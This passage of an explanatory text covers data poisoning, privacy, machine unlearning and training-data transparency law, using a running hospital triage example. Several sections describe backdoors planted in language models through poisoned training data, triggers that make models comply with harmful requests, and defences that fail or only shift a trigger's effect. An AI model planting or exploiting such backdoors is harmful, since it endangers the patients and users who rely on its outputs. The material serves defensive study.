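The following figures leave out δ, which would weaken the bound somewhat. Suppose clean training has a 1% chance of producing a model that overlooks a certain patient. At ε = 0.1, ten poisoned notes can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, which is still a useful limit. For this outcome, the guarantee stops being useful at 47 notes, because the bound on the probability rises above one and no longer excludes anything. With 250 notes, the chance could be multiplied by up to about 7 × 10¹⁰, which puts the bound at about 700 million.

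Table: the largest factor by which k records can change an outcome's probability, with δ left out

| Records (k) | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 403 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 50 | 148 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| 250 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10²¹⁷ |

Because the guarantee fails for 250 records, differential privacy gives no reason to expect an attack of that size to fail, though it still might. A vote among more than 500 nearly unanimous models can still give a guarantee against 249 records, so voting is better for proving resistance to larger attacks, while differential privacy is better for protecting one patient.

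### Training large models privately

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes the usual way to train with differential privacy. Each training step limits how much any one example can change the model's parameters, then adds random noise to the combined change, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular example contributed.

The cap also defends against extreme records. In the earlier blood pressure example, ten false readings raised the average by 98 points. If no reading could influence the estimate more than one 20 points away from it, and most true readings were within 20 points of the average, the same false readings would raise the estimate by about 0.2 points. The cap is less effective against a poisoned note that looks ordinary, because such a note has no more influence than a genuine one.

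The noise added for differential privacy requires more computation, because a developer has to average it out over very large batches. When it came out, Google's one-billion-parameter *VaultGemma* (2025) was the largest publicly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Each of its 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In total, it trained on about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion.

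When Google ran the usual extraction test on about a million training passages, VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even approximately, whereas every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount. But VaultGemma answered only 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while an ordinary Gemma model of similar size answered 40%. Google compares VaultGemma's general usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

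VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for each person. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. If a document fits into one sequence but appears seven times, the guarantee allows it to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Somebody whose address is on a hundred web pages gets even less protection. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much three poisoned sequences can raise the probability of an outcome that would otherwise have a 1% chance.

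Private training can also make a model's claims less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were newer than its original training data. They asked it to write articles on some of the same topics and checked its claims against the originals. On AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 apparently did not improve its accuracy on this test.

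Human graders found a larger difference. In the better articles, the original text supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims, compared with 32% of those from the private model at ε = 16. The private model made false claims about what it had failed to learn instead of leaving it out.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that a privately trained model learned a fact only if it recurred several times. This is to be expected from the definition of differential privacy, since a method that hides the effect of any single record also hides the effect of useful ones. This is awkward for the hospital, because the patients who most need privacy are often those with rare diseases, and the model would have to learn about those diseases from their notes. Meanwhile, a false claim that a poisoner repeats in 250 documents is frequent enough for the model to learn.

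Differential privacy still seems worth using for some fine-tuning on medical notes despite its drawbacks, particularly when the model needs to recognise only common conditions. Unlike a filter on the model's answers, it also protects the notes if someone steals the model's files. But a hospital that fine-tunes a public model with differential privacy protects only its own notes, and the people in the model's pretraining data remain as exposed as before.

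### Rewriting the training text

In *Be Kind, Rewrite* (May 2026), Halloran and Bhatt proposed changing the records themselves before training. For each training example, a program finds the three most similar examples in a collection the developer trusts. A language model then rewrites the training example without any harmful content, using the trusted examples as a guide to safe phrasing. The developer trains on the rewritten version.

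Halloran and Bhatt tested this on four public models with one to eight billion parameters and five kinds of backdoor, all meant to make a model answer harmful requests it should refuse. Half of the 800 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Rewriting reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, or to 40.2% without the trusted examples. For one combination of model and attack, the whole process took 38.5% longer than with no defence. Models trained on a rewritten set of ordinary examples did at least as well, on average, on seven standard tests.

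A backdoor that works 31% of the time is still a serious fault. The method also left some damage when the poison had no trigger and was meant to weaken a model's refusals in general. After this attack, the four models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. Rewriting reduced this to between 26% and 35%, but the two Llama models had complied with less than 3% before they were poisoned.

Halloran and Bhatt also prove that rewriting with the trusted examples is more likely to produce a harmless result than rewriting without them. The theorem gives no figure for how much poison gets through. It also assumes that the examples help, meaning that they are more likely to accompany harmless text than malicious text, so it adds little to the experiments.

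The bigger limitation is that the rewriter works only if the text contains something harmful to remove. Its instructions state that an attacker has made the text toxic or malicious, which suits these attacks but not a set of true notes chosen to mislead the hospital's model. A fluent false claim may also survive, as most did when Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned web pages. Halloran and Bhatt did not test poison written to survive the rewriting, and the rewriter could itself have been poisoned.

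They did not test privacy either. Rewriting could prevent a model from reproducing a patient's note word for word, and a rewriter could drop names and phone numbers if instructed to. But a faithful rewrite would still identify a patient described as "a retired bishop with a rare blood disease", because it keeps those facts.

### Checking where a record came from

A developer can also check whether anyone else has changed the data. Comparing file hashes shows whether a downloaded picture is the one that the curator saw. A digital signature can show who supplied the picture, which a hash can't. If each nurse's account signs its notes with a secret key, the hospital can verify that a note came from that account and that nobody has edited it since.

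Both checks need few resources and produce almost no false matches. They would stop the stranger who buys a lapsed web address and replaces the runner's photograph, and an intruder who changes labels in the hospital's database without the keys. They cannot detect a record that was false from the start. The nurse who lowered urgency levels to hide long waits would have signed every note correctly. If a curator computes hashes after poisoned records have entered a dataset, those records will pass the check too.

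Provenance records are most useful once somebody has found a problem. If the hospital learns that one account was stolen in March, it can list every note the account signed from then on, including notes that look harmless. A filter that judges notes by their content could not produce this list. When the problem is a wrong answer, influence functions can help by suggesting which records contributed to it.

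Provenance records help the hospital find a patient's notes when the patient asks for their removal, but they don't show that the patient agreed to the notes being used in training. Provenance records can also leak private information. If a curator publishes the hashes of all the files in a dataset, anyone with an exact copy of a file can check with certainty whether it was included. If the hashed content is a short secret such as a phone number, an outsider could hash every possible number and look for a match.

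### Retraining without the record

If the hospital finds the bad notes after training its model, it needs *machine unlearning*, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if those notes had never been used. People may also have a legal right to have their data erased. The most reliable method is to delete the notes and train again from scratch. This is practical for a classifier fine-tuned on 10,000 notes, but repeating the pretraining of a large language model for each erasure request is not.

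Retraining also works only as well as the search for bad records. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left undetected in the training set will put the trigger into the new model. If a developer retrains after finding and removing only 100 of the 250 poisoned documents behind a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues tested, the remaining 150 might be enough to plant it again. Privacy requests are usually easier in this respect because the person or hospital can say which records to delete, although other copies may exist.

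Splitting the data reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. If the hospital has trained 101 models on separate parts, it can delete a patient's note and retrain only the model for that part, because the other 100 were not trained on it. This takes about 1% of the computation needed to retrain them all. The result is the same as if the note had never been there, provided that deleting it doesn't move other notes between parts. Levine and Feizi's assignment rule prevents such moves.

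This saving shrinks as the number of records grows. If m records are scattered at random over 101 parts, the number of parts that need retraining is, on average,

$$101\left(1-\left(\tfrac{100}{101}\right)^{m}\right)$$

which comes to 64 parts for 100 records and 93 for 250. Removing a large batch of poison would therefore cost nearly as much as starting again, while removing one patient would remain cheap. The method suits privacy better than it suits poisoning, and the accuracy cost of small parts applies to both.

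### Cheaper methods and their failures

*Approximate unlearning* modifies the existing model with the aim of bringing it close to what retraining would have produced. One common method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to increase the loss on the unwanted records. Developers can also continue training on only the remaining data, in the hope that this will remove the influence of the unwanted records.

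In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned samples and allowed it up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on small photographs and on GPT-2 fine-tuned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. No method matched retraining across all kinds of poison.

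The results varied with the method and the type of poison. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images had reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten labels. But further training on clean data mostly failed against poison aimed at particular images.

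Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned samples move the parameters further than ordinary ones do, so there is more to undo. They also seem to move them in directions that clean data hardly affects. The simple triage model described earlier had the same problem, since more training on honest notes would not change its rule about "arrived by blue tram". Both explanations remain hypotheses because the evidence for them comes from much simpler models than the ones that failed.

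Later work is more encouraging, though it doesn't overturn the result. *DUP* (2025) first looks for poisoned samples with two detectors, one of them spectral signatures, and then removes the backdoor from a language model by training a small set of additional parameters. It reports success against several attacks and on several kinds of model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applied gradient ascent on about 1,000 detected samples to models that summarise text. This took 30 to 40 minutes on one processor and barely lowered the quality of the summaries, partly because the program took small steps and restored an earlier copy of the model if quality fell too far. *MUBox* (2025), a broader comparison, found that success depended heavily on the type of poison and the setting, much as Pawelczyk and colleagues had.

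Some attempts to remove a backdoor may appear to succeed but only change which wrong answer the trigger produces. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains how this happens with gradient ascent. Suppose a trigger phrase makes a triage model give a heart attack the lowest of five urgency levels with 90% confidence, and the second-lowest level gets most of the remaining 10%. Gradient ascent lowers the score of the lowest level and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the second-lowest level gains most. The original attack then appears to have failed, although the phrase still delays the patient's treatment.

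Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer whether or not a note contains the trigger. This is the right objective, and they report less shifting than with existing methods. But the defender must know or reconstruct the trigger, and they say the method does not guarantee deletion.

An attacker can also slow down unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned records designed to take unusually long to remove. A malicious user could submit such records and then demand their deletion. The attack works on approximate unlearning methods whose running time depends on the data.

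If the hospital knows the trigger and only wants to disable the backdoor, one of these methods may be good enough, at least until it can retrain. Disabling the backdoor is a weaker goal than removing all of the records' influence on the model, and it may not be enough for a patient who has asked to be forgotten.

### What would prove that a record is gone

In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that asking a model about a deleted record is the wrong way to test whether the record's influence has been removed. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about a patient passes this test, although the information may still be in its parameters. In several studies they cite, supposedly forgotten material came back after the question was rephrased, the model was fine-tuned a little further, or its parameters were stored at lower precision. They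 would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that produce a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data, and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal.

A model can also fail the test even if it retains nothing from the deleted record. If the hospital deletes a note about a sprained ankle and retrains, the new model will still classify the note correctly, because its training data includes hundreds of similar notes. The test should therefore compare the model with one retrained without the record.

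Membership inference seems more suitable, but Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the usual version made most of the eight unlearning methods look successful when they were not. They built a more sensitive test by adding faint random noise to some training images and recording it. After training, the model responds slightly more to changes along the recorded noise pattern than to changes along a new one. Successful unlearning should remove this difference, but none of the eight methods removed it completely from the image classifier.

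Such a test can show that a method has failed, but passing it proves little, since the record may have left traces that the test doesn't detect. The test also has to be prepared before training, so it can't be used for a patient's note that the model has already been trained on.

A stricter, formal standard for approximate unlearning can apply the inequality from differential privacy to the unlearned model and a model retrained without the record. Testing this experimentally would require retraining without the record many times and comparing the results, which takes far more computation than the single retraining the developer wanted to avoid. The inequality is also meaningful only when ε is small, because a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 2 already satisfies it at that ε for any one record, without any deletion.

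Proof that a record's influence was removed has to come from the training procedure rather than from inspecting the finished model, because the same parameters could in principle have come from training with or without the record. The hospital could keep a signed list of the notes in each part, fix the order of the notes and all the random choices in training, and publish a hash of each trained model. After a deletion, an auditor could retrain the affected part's model on the shortened list and check that the hash matches. Levine and Feizi already fix the order and the random choices because their guarantee depends on it. Getting identical results on different hardware can be difficult, however.

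Even this would prove only that the hospital's fine-tuning did not use the listed note. The patient's details might also be in another patient's note, such as a relative's, or in the public model the hospital started from. To rule out the public model, the auditor would need a reliable record of its pretraining data.

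## What transparency about training data requires

A hospital can keep careful records of its own notes, but it knows only what the developer discloses about a downloaded model's pretraining data. "Transparency" can mean very different disclosures. A disclosure's value depends on what the developer reveals, who can see it, and what those people can then do. A developer could state that it used "publicly available text" or share the text itself, but only the text would let anyone search for planted documents.

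Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish documentation, which describes the data, from access, which lets outsiders query or read it. They argue that lawmakers often demand only documentation when their goals require access. Two cases illustrate the difference: a patient wants to know whether a model's training set includes her medical record, and a researcher suspects that somebody has planted 250 documents among the 100 million in a pretraining set.

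### From a description to the data itself

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset come with a *datasheet*, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. The curator answers a standard list of questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it.

A datasheet can be enough for the patient if the dataset is small and complete. If the hospital states that it used a note from every emergency patient in 2024, and she was one of them, she knows her record is there. She can't learn this from a datasheet for a dataset collected from the web. CommonPool's curators, for example, gave a general warning about sensitive data, but it didn't help anyone find out whether the dataset contained theirs. The researcher learns even less, because curators can describe only what they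 know. At most, the datasheet might reveal a weakness, such as a curator's failure to check downloaded files against hashes.

A *public summary* describes all of a model's training data, often in a few pages, so it gives little detail about each source. If the summary names Common Crawl, the patient learns that the developer may have collected a web page about her, but not whether filtering removed it.

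A *searchable dataset* lets outsiders check for particular text. In the simplest version, someone submits a document and gets a yes or no. Shen and colleagues note that this works only if the document is long and distinctive enough, since different sources overlap. The patient could submit a sentence from her note if she had a copy, though a "no" would not rule out a reworded version. The researcher could find all 250 planted documents by searching for their shared trigger phrase. Microsoft's backdoor scanner extracts suspected triggers from a model, and searching the training set for each one would show how many documents contain it and which websites they came from.

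A developer might instead publish a random sample. A 1% sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one of the 250 planted documents. But the sample would hold a million documents, which would take one person about eight years to read, and the researcher would have to recognise the two or three planted ones. The patient's single record has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so she learns almost nothing if she doesn't find it.

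*Tracing* starts from a model's answer and looks for matching training text. The Allen Institute for AI released a tool in 2025, OLMoTrace, that does this for its own models, whose training data is public. It highlights stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training set and shows the documents that contain them. If a chatbot repeated the patient's diagnosis, she might find the source this way. Tracing can't find a memorised record that the model never outputs, and a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. Tracing would help the researcher with a false claim that the model repeats, but not with a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

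Finally, a developer can give an auditor *confidential access* to the whole dataset. A 2024 court order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit by book authors, set terms for a similar arrangement, in which the plaintiffs' side could inspect training data on a secured computer without internet access. An auditor could look for the patient's record at her request, and could run filters and clustering methods over all 100 million documents. However, even a very good filter would still flag about 100,000 clean documents.

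The auditor also has to know that the data is complete. Shen and colleagues explain that an auditor can test whether a model was trained on the documents a developer supplied, for example by comparing how well the model predicts them with how well it predicts text it never saw. Testing whether the developer left something out is much harder, because the auditor doesn't know what to test for.

Table: what each kind of disclosure would let a patient and a researcher do

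| Disclosure | Who sees the data or description | Could the patient find her record? | Could the researcher find 250 planted documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Everyone | Only if the dataset covers a whole group that includes her | No |
| Public summary | Everyone | No | No |
| Random 1% sample | Everyone | 1% chance | It probably contains some, but they are hard to recognise |
| Searchable dataset | Anyone with access to the search tool | Yes, if she knows its wording and nobody has changed it | Yes, with a phrase that they share |
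| Tracing | Users of the model | Only if the model outputs it | Only if the model repeats their text |
| Confidential access | An auditor | Yes, through the auditor | Possibly, with filters and a lot of reading |

### The argument for requiring disclosure

The argument for making developers disclose their training data has four premises:

1. Training data can harm people outside the company, so they have a reasonable claim to know about it.
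2. They can't find out what they need to know by examining the finished model.
3. If they had the information, somebody would use it to prevent or repair some of the harm.
4. These benefits are worth the costs to developers, to the people in the data and to security.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, disputes that the public has much use for the information. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), part of its lawsuit against California, its lawyers wrote that consumers are "far more interested in evaluating how a model performs". Supporters of the law compare disclosure to an ingredient label. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) gives examples of people who would use one, including parents, financial advisers and buyers in regulated industries. xAI is probably right about most individual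 users, but the argument doesn't depend on most people reading the disclosure. Few shoppers need an ingredient list, but someone with an allergy does, and a hospital choosing a model is in a similar position.

Disclosure is still needed when a model has been tested, because ordinary tests can miss both backdoors and memorised records. Shen and colleagues add that questioning a model cannot establish whether people consented to the use of their data.

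It is less certain whether anyone would act on the information. Shen and colleagues describe an "impact gap" between what developers disclose and what they or the public then do differently, and cite research that found most people consider mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of contents doesn't explain the choices behind it. For example, companies do not disclose how their crawlers select pages. Research on crawlers shows that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites, but people can't object to choices they don't know anyone made.

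Still, outsiders who could examine the data itself have changed how curators work. Carlini and colleagues could count the lapsed addresses in image datasets because the lists of addresses were public, and six of those datasets now include hashes. Hong and colleagues could estimate the number of résumés in CommonPool for the same reason. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, estimated that at least 122 million of CommonPool's image-caption pairs carried some sign of a copyright notice. Of the pairs from the 50 largest domains, 60% came from websites whose terms prohibit automated copying. A summary stating that the dataset "may include copyrighted material" would have revealed none of this. These examples support the premise much more for access to the data than for short descriptions of it.

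### Trade secrets

xAI argues that developers compete by finding good data that their rivals lack, so disclosure would give competitors "a roadmap" for copying its models. This is plausible for a list of specific sources. It is much less plausible for a statement that a company uses web pages and licensed data, which everyone in the industry already assumes.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic published their disclosures without apparent difficulty, which weakens xAI's claim. But this was largely because their disclosures were general. The details that would help the patient or the researcher are closer to what a company might reasonably want to protect.

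Trade secrecy is therefore a good objection to publishing everything, but a weaker one to letting an auditor see it. Another California law, SB 53, lets AI developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. Another compromise is a search tool that tells a patient whether a dataset includes her record. Each answer would reveal almost nothing to a rival, although the developer would have to stop rivals from automating millions of searches.

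### The privacy of the people in the data

Publishing a training set so that people can find their own data also lets strangers find it. Hong and colleagues could look for passports in CommonPool because it is public, and anyone else could do the same. Even a search tool can do harm if it accepts names, because an employer could use it to find out whether a job applicant is in an HIV clinic's records.

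The objection is strongest for private records such as the hospital's notes, which should not become public for the sake of transparency. Researchers can instead apply for access under an agreement, as they do for MIMIC-IV. The hospital could confirm each patient's identity before answering her question. Publishing pages that are already on the open web adds less risk, though collecting them in one place still adds some.

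The benefit of secrecy is also limited. Keeping a dataset confidential protects people from anyone who would browse it, but does not remove their records from the model. It also prevents anyone outside the company from pointing out that a filter failed to blur faces.

### Security

The security objection to transparency is clearest when a dataset consists of web addresses. Anyone can revisit the addresses, compare the files with their recorded hashes and report what has changed. But a poisoner can use the same list to find lapsed domains to buy, because developers will download files from those addresses in the future.

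This risk applies mainly to datasets that other people will download again. If a company has already collected its pages and trained a model, publishing the pages' addresses can't change that model, though it may reveal which sites the company's crawler will revisit. A curator can reduce the risk by publishing hashes of the pages with the list of addresses, or by distributing a fixed copy where privacy and copyright allow it.

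Other disclosures can help an attacker. Someone who plants comments on web pages, as Graf and colleagues simulated, could use a search tool to check which comments reached the training data and write more like them. Explaining how a filter works carries a similar risk. For example, a poisoner who reads the K2-Horizon report learns that a document needs to satisfy only one of the three quality classifiers.

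These are good reasons to limit searches, and perhaps to delay publishing some details until a developer has replaced a filter. They are weaker reasons for hiding the data altogether, because attackers can already post poisoned text widely and wait for developers to collect it, while outside researchers can't look for that text without access to the data.

### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that are available to the public in California and that developers released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, from an archive of AI laws, lists twelve topics that the summary has to cover:

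- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when the developer collected the data.
- **Contents:** the approximate number of data points, their types, and whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information.
- **Use:** how the datasets serve the system's purpose, when the developer first used them, whether and why it cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data.

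The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, as well as defence systems available only to federal agencies. It probably doesn't cover the hospital's triage system, which isn't open to the public, but it could cover the downloaded model.

Even if a developer answered all twelve questions completely, the patient would not learn whether her record is in the data. The law uses the definition of personal information in California's privacy act, which leaves out some publicly available information, so a developer may not have to count a résumé it copied from an open web page as personal information. The researcher might learn that the developer cleaned its data, but the law doesn't specifically require the developer to report any checks for poisoning.

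The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named specific datasets in its California disclosure. Both describe general categories, such as public information and data from partners and users. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI groups the data for all its systems together and says collection began around 2018. xAI also lists only broad categories of data.

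It isn't clear whether this is enough, because the law doesn't define "high-level". Another law firm, ECJ, says that one summary of all a developer's datasets arguably defeats the law's purpose. If a developer bought several datasets through a broker, for instance, naming the broker might not reveal who originally supplied the data. Sokhansanj noted in January that California's attorney general had issued no guidance. AB 2013 also has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

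### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and posted a limited disclosure the next day. It argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation, forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

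Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that he found xAI's trade secret claims too general. The company had argued that differences between datasets matter competitively, but had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual.

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of Judge Bernal's reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than political speech. California would then have to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI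 would eventually win, because evidence might show that high-level summaries have little value for important decisions. He considered it too early to call the law unconstitutionally vague.

If California accepts very general summaries of training data, xAI will struggle to show that it has lost a trade secret, but the state will find it harder to show that the summaries help anyone. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen xAI's trade secret claim.

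xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard the case on November 18. Popular AI reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until the appeal is over, and developers still have to publish their summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement temporarily, so the constitutional questions could stay open even after the court rules.

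### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Open Future, a group that campaigns for more disclosure, writes in *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* that the summary is meant for people with a legitimate interest in the data, such as copyright holders and privacy watchdogs.

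Developers must follow a template that the European Commission's AI Office published in July 2025. It has sections for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. For crawled data, large developers list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content collected, and smaller ones list fewer.

The domain list is more specific than anything California clearly requires, but it favours large websites. A patient who wrote about her illness on a small blog would probably not find it listed, and neither would a researcher looking for a little-known site that somebody had bought to plant documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* also criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures. OpenAI's "more than 10 trillion" tokens for GPT-6 Astra, for example, could mean 11 trillion or 100 trillion.

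The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but enforcement of the summary requirement began on August 2, and developers who don't comply risk fines. Under the Act as passed in 2024, developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply for those models.

AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, has searched for these summaries and graded them. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and another 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which AIAL found none. Smaller developers did best. Summaries from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France received an A+ for usefulness, while no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta got higher than a C.

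Table: AIAL's grades for some of the summaries published under the EU AI Act

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

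The good grades show that a developer can write a useful summary with the existing template. The largest companies may find this harder, since they may use more private data and face more copyright suits. Orr argues that such suits have encouraged developers to reveal less.

### Transparency scores

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers more than training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

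Part of this fall may come from changes in the method, since the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies that scored poorly. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

Twenty of the indicators concern training data, one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Most require descriptions, such as the five largest sources of licensed data or the mix of languages. The only two that go much further are whether a third party has direct access to the data and whether the company describes it well enough for outsiders to reproduce it.

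Releasing a model's parameters did not guarantee openness about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored in the bottom half, although anyone can download their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

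The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the data, computing and other resources behind their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy. If so, a hospital could learn more by requiring disclosure in its contract than by reading public summaries. It would still have to check the specific model it wants. IBM has the highest score in the Index's history, but AIAL could not find EU summaries for four of its recent Granite models.

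## Who is accountable for training data

A patient gains little from knowing that her medical record is in a training set unless someone has to answer her questions about it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Disclosure laws mostly cover the explanation, so a company can publish a vague summary without anyone questioning it.

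Accountability in this sense differs from causing harm, being to blame for it, or being legally liable. A nurse who types an accurate note helps cause a leak if a model later memorises and reveals it, but the nurse did nothing wrong. Blame requires some fault, usually that a person knew or should have known about a danger and could have acted differently. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it without fault, for example on a careful manufacturer whose product is defective. A hospital can be accountable for a leak without being to blame or liable, because it has to explain what happened even if it did nothing wrong.

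### Many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum, the philosopher who later proposed contextual integrity, examined why people so rarely answer for harm done by computers. She applied what the political theorist Dennis Thompson had called the *problem of many hands*. People normally blame someone who both helped cause a harm and was at fault. When many people build a system together, the person whose action caused the harm may not have known about the danger, and the person who knew may not have been able to prevent it. Nobody then seems to deserve the blame, even if the harm was avoidable.

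Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, the manufacturer had left out hardware safety locks that earlier machines had, and operators had grown used to meaningless error messages. No single person had made all these mistakes. Nissenbaum concluded that several people can each be responsible for the same harm, and that one person's share does not shrink because others contributed.

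She also described how programmers treat faults as inevitable and how companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. Both habits are common among people who publish training data. CommonPool's curators warned about sensitive data, said that their dataset was for academic research and did not condone its use in deployed models, but Hong and colleagues point out that its licence allows commercial use. LAION-5B's creators had advised against using their dataset in deployed systems without careful study, and companies trained Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen on parts of it. Such warnings help careful developers, but they don't settle what curators owe to the people in the data.

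### The medical photographs in LAION-5B

In 2022, Ars Technica reported that an artist who goes by the name Lapine had searched LAION-5B for her own face and found photographs her doctor took in 2013 for her medical file. She had not agreed to their publication. The doctor had since died, and she suspected that the pictures had left the practice after his death. When she looked for a way to remove them, one of the dataset's creators said that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

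That answer is partly right, because only the host can take down the original file, which keeps it out of later downloads. When Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool in 2025, 21.4% of the images were no longer available, most often because the link was dead. But the dataset still lists a missing image's address and caption, and taking down the image does not change models already trained on it.

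The curators could also have removed the link themselves, even though they did not host the image. In December 2023 they withdrew LAION-5B after a researcher found that it linked to images of child sexual abuse hosted elsewhere, and in August 2024 they released a new version without the links to the detected images.

The EU's highest court rejected a similar argument in 2014, in a case against Google. A Spanish man wanted the search engine to stop listing old newspaper notices about his debts when people searched for his name. The court held that Google was responsible for its own use of his personal data, separately from the newspaper, and might have to remove a link even if the page was lawful. The curator of a dataset of links also collects, organises and spreads other people's pages, although a dataset is not a search engine. LAION is a German association, so the GDPR applies to its work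 wherever the person in a photograph lives, though the regulation makes some allowances for research.

It may be impossible to find one person to blame for what happened to Lapine, since nobody knows who put the photographs online. It is easier to identify who can explain each part of it. The medical practice can explain how it stored its files, the host how it handles complaints, the curators why their filters let medical photographs through, and each developer whether it trained on the pictures. None of them can reasonably use another party's mistake as an excuse not to explain its own part.

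### A planted record and a missed emergency

When training data is poisoned, the people who may be accountable include someone who intended the harm. Suppose a hospital buys its triage system from a company that trained it on a public collection of emergency notes. Before the company used the collection, a stranger added false notes in which elderly patients with stomach pain were rated "not urgent". The system gives a real patient the same rating, and she waits for hours with a ruptured appendix.

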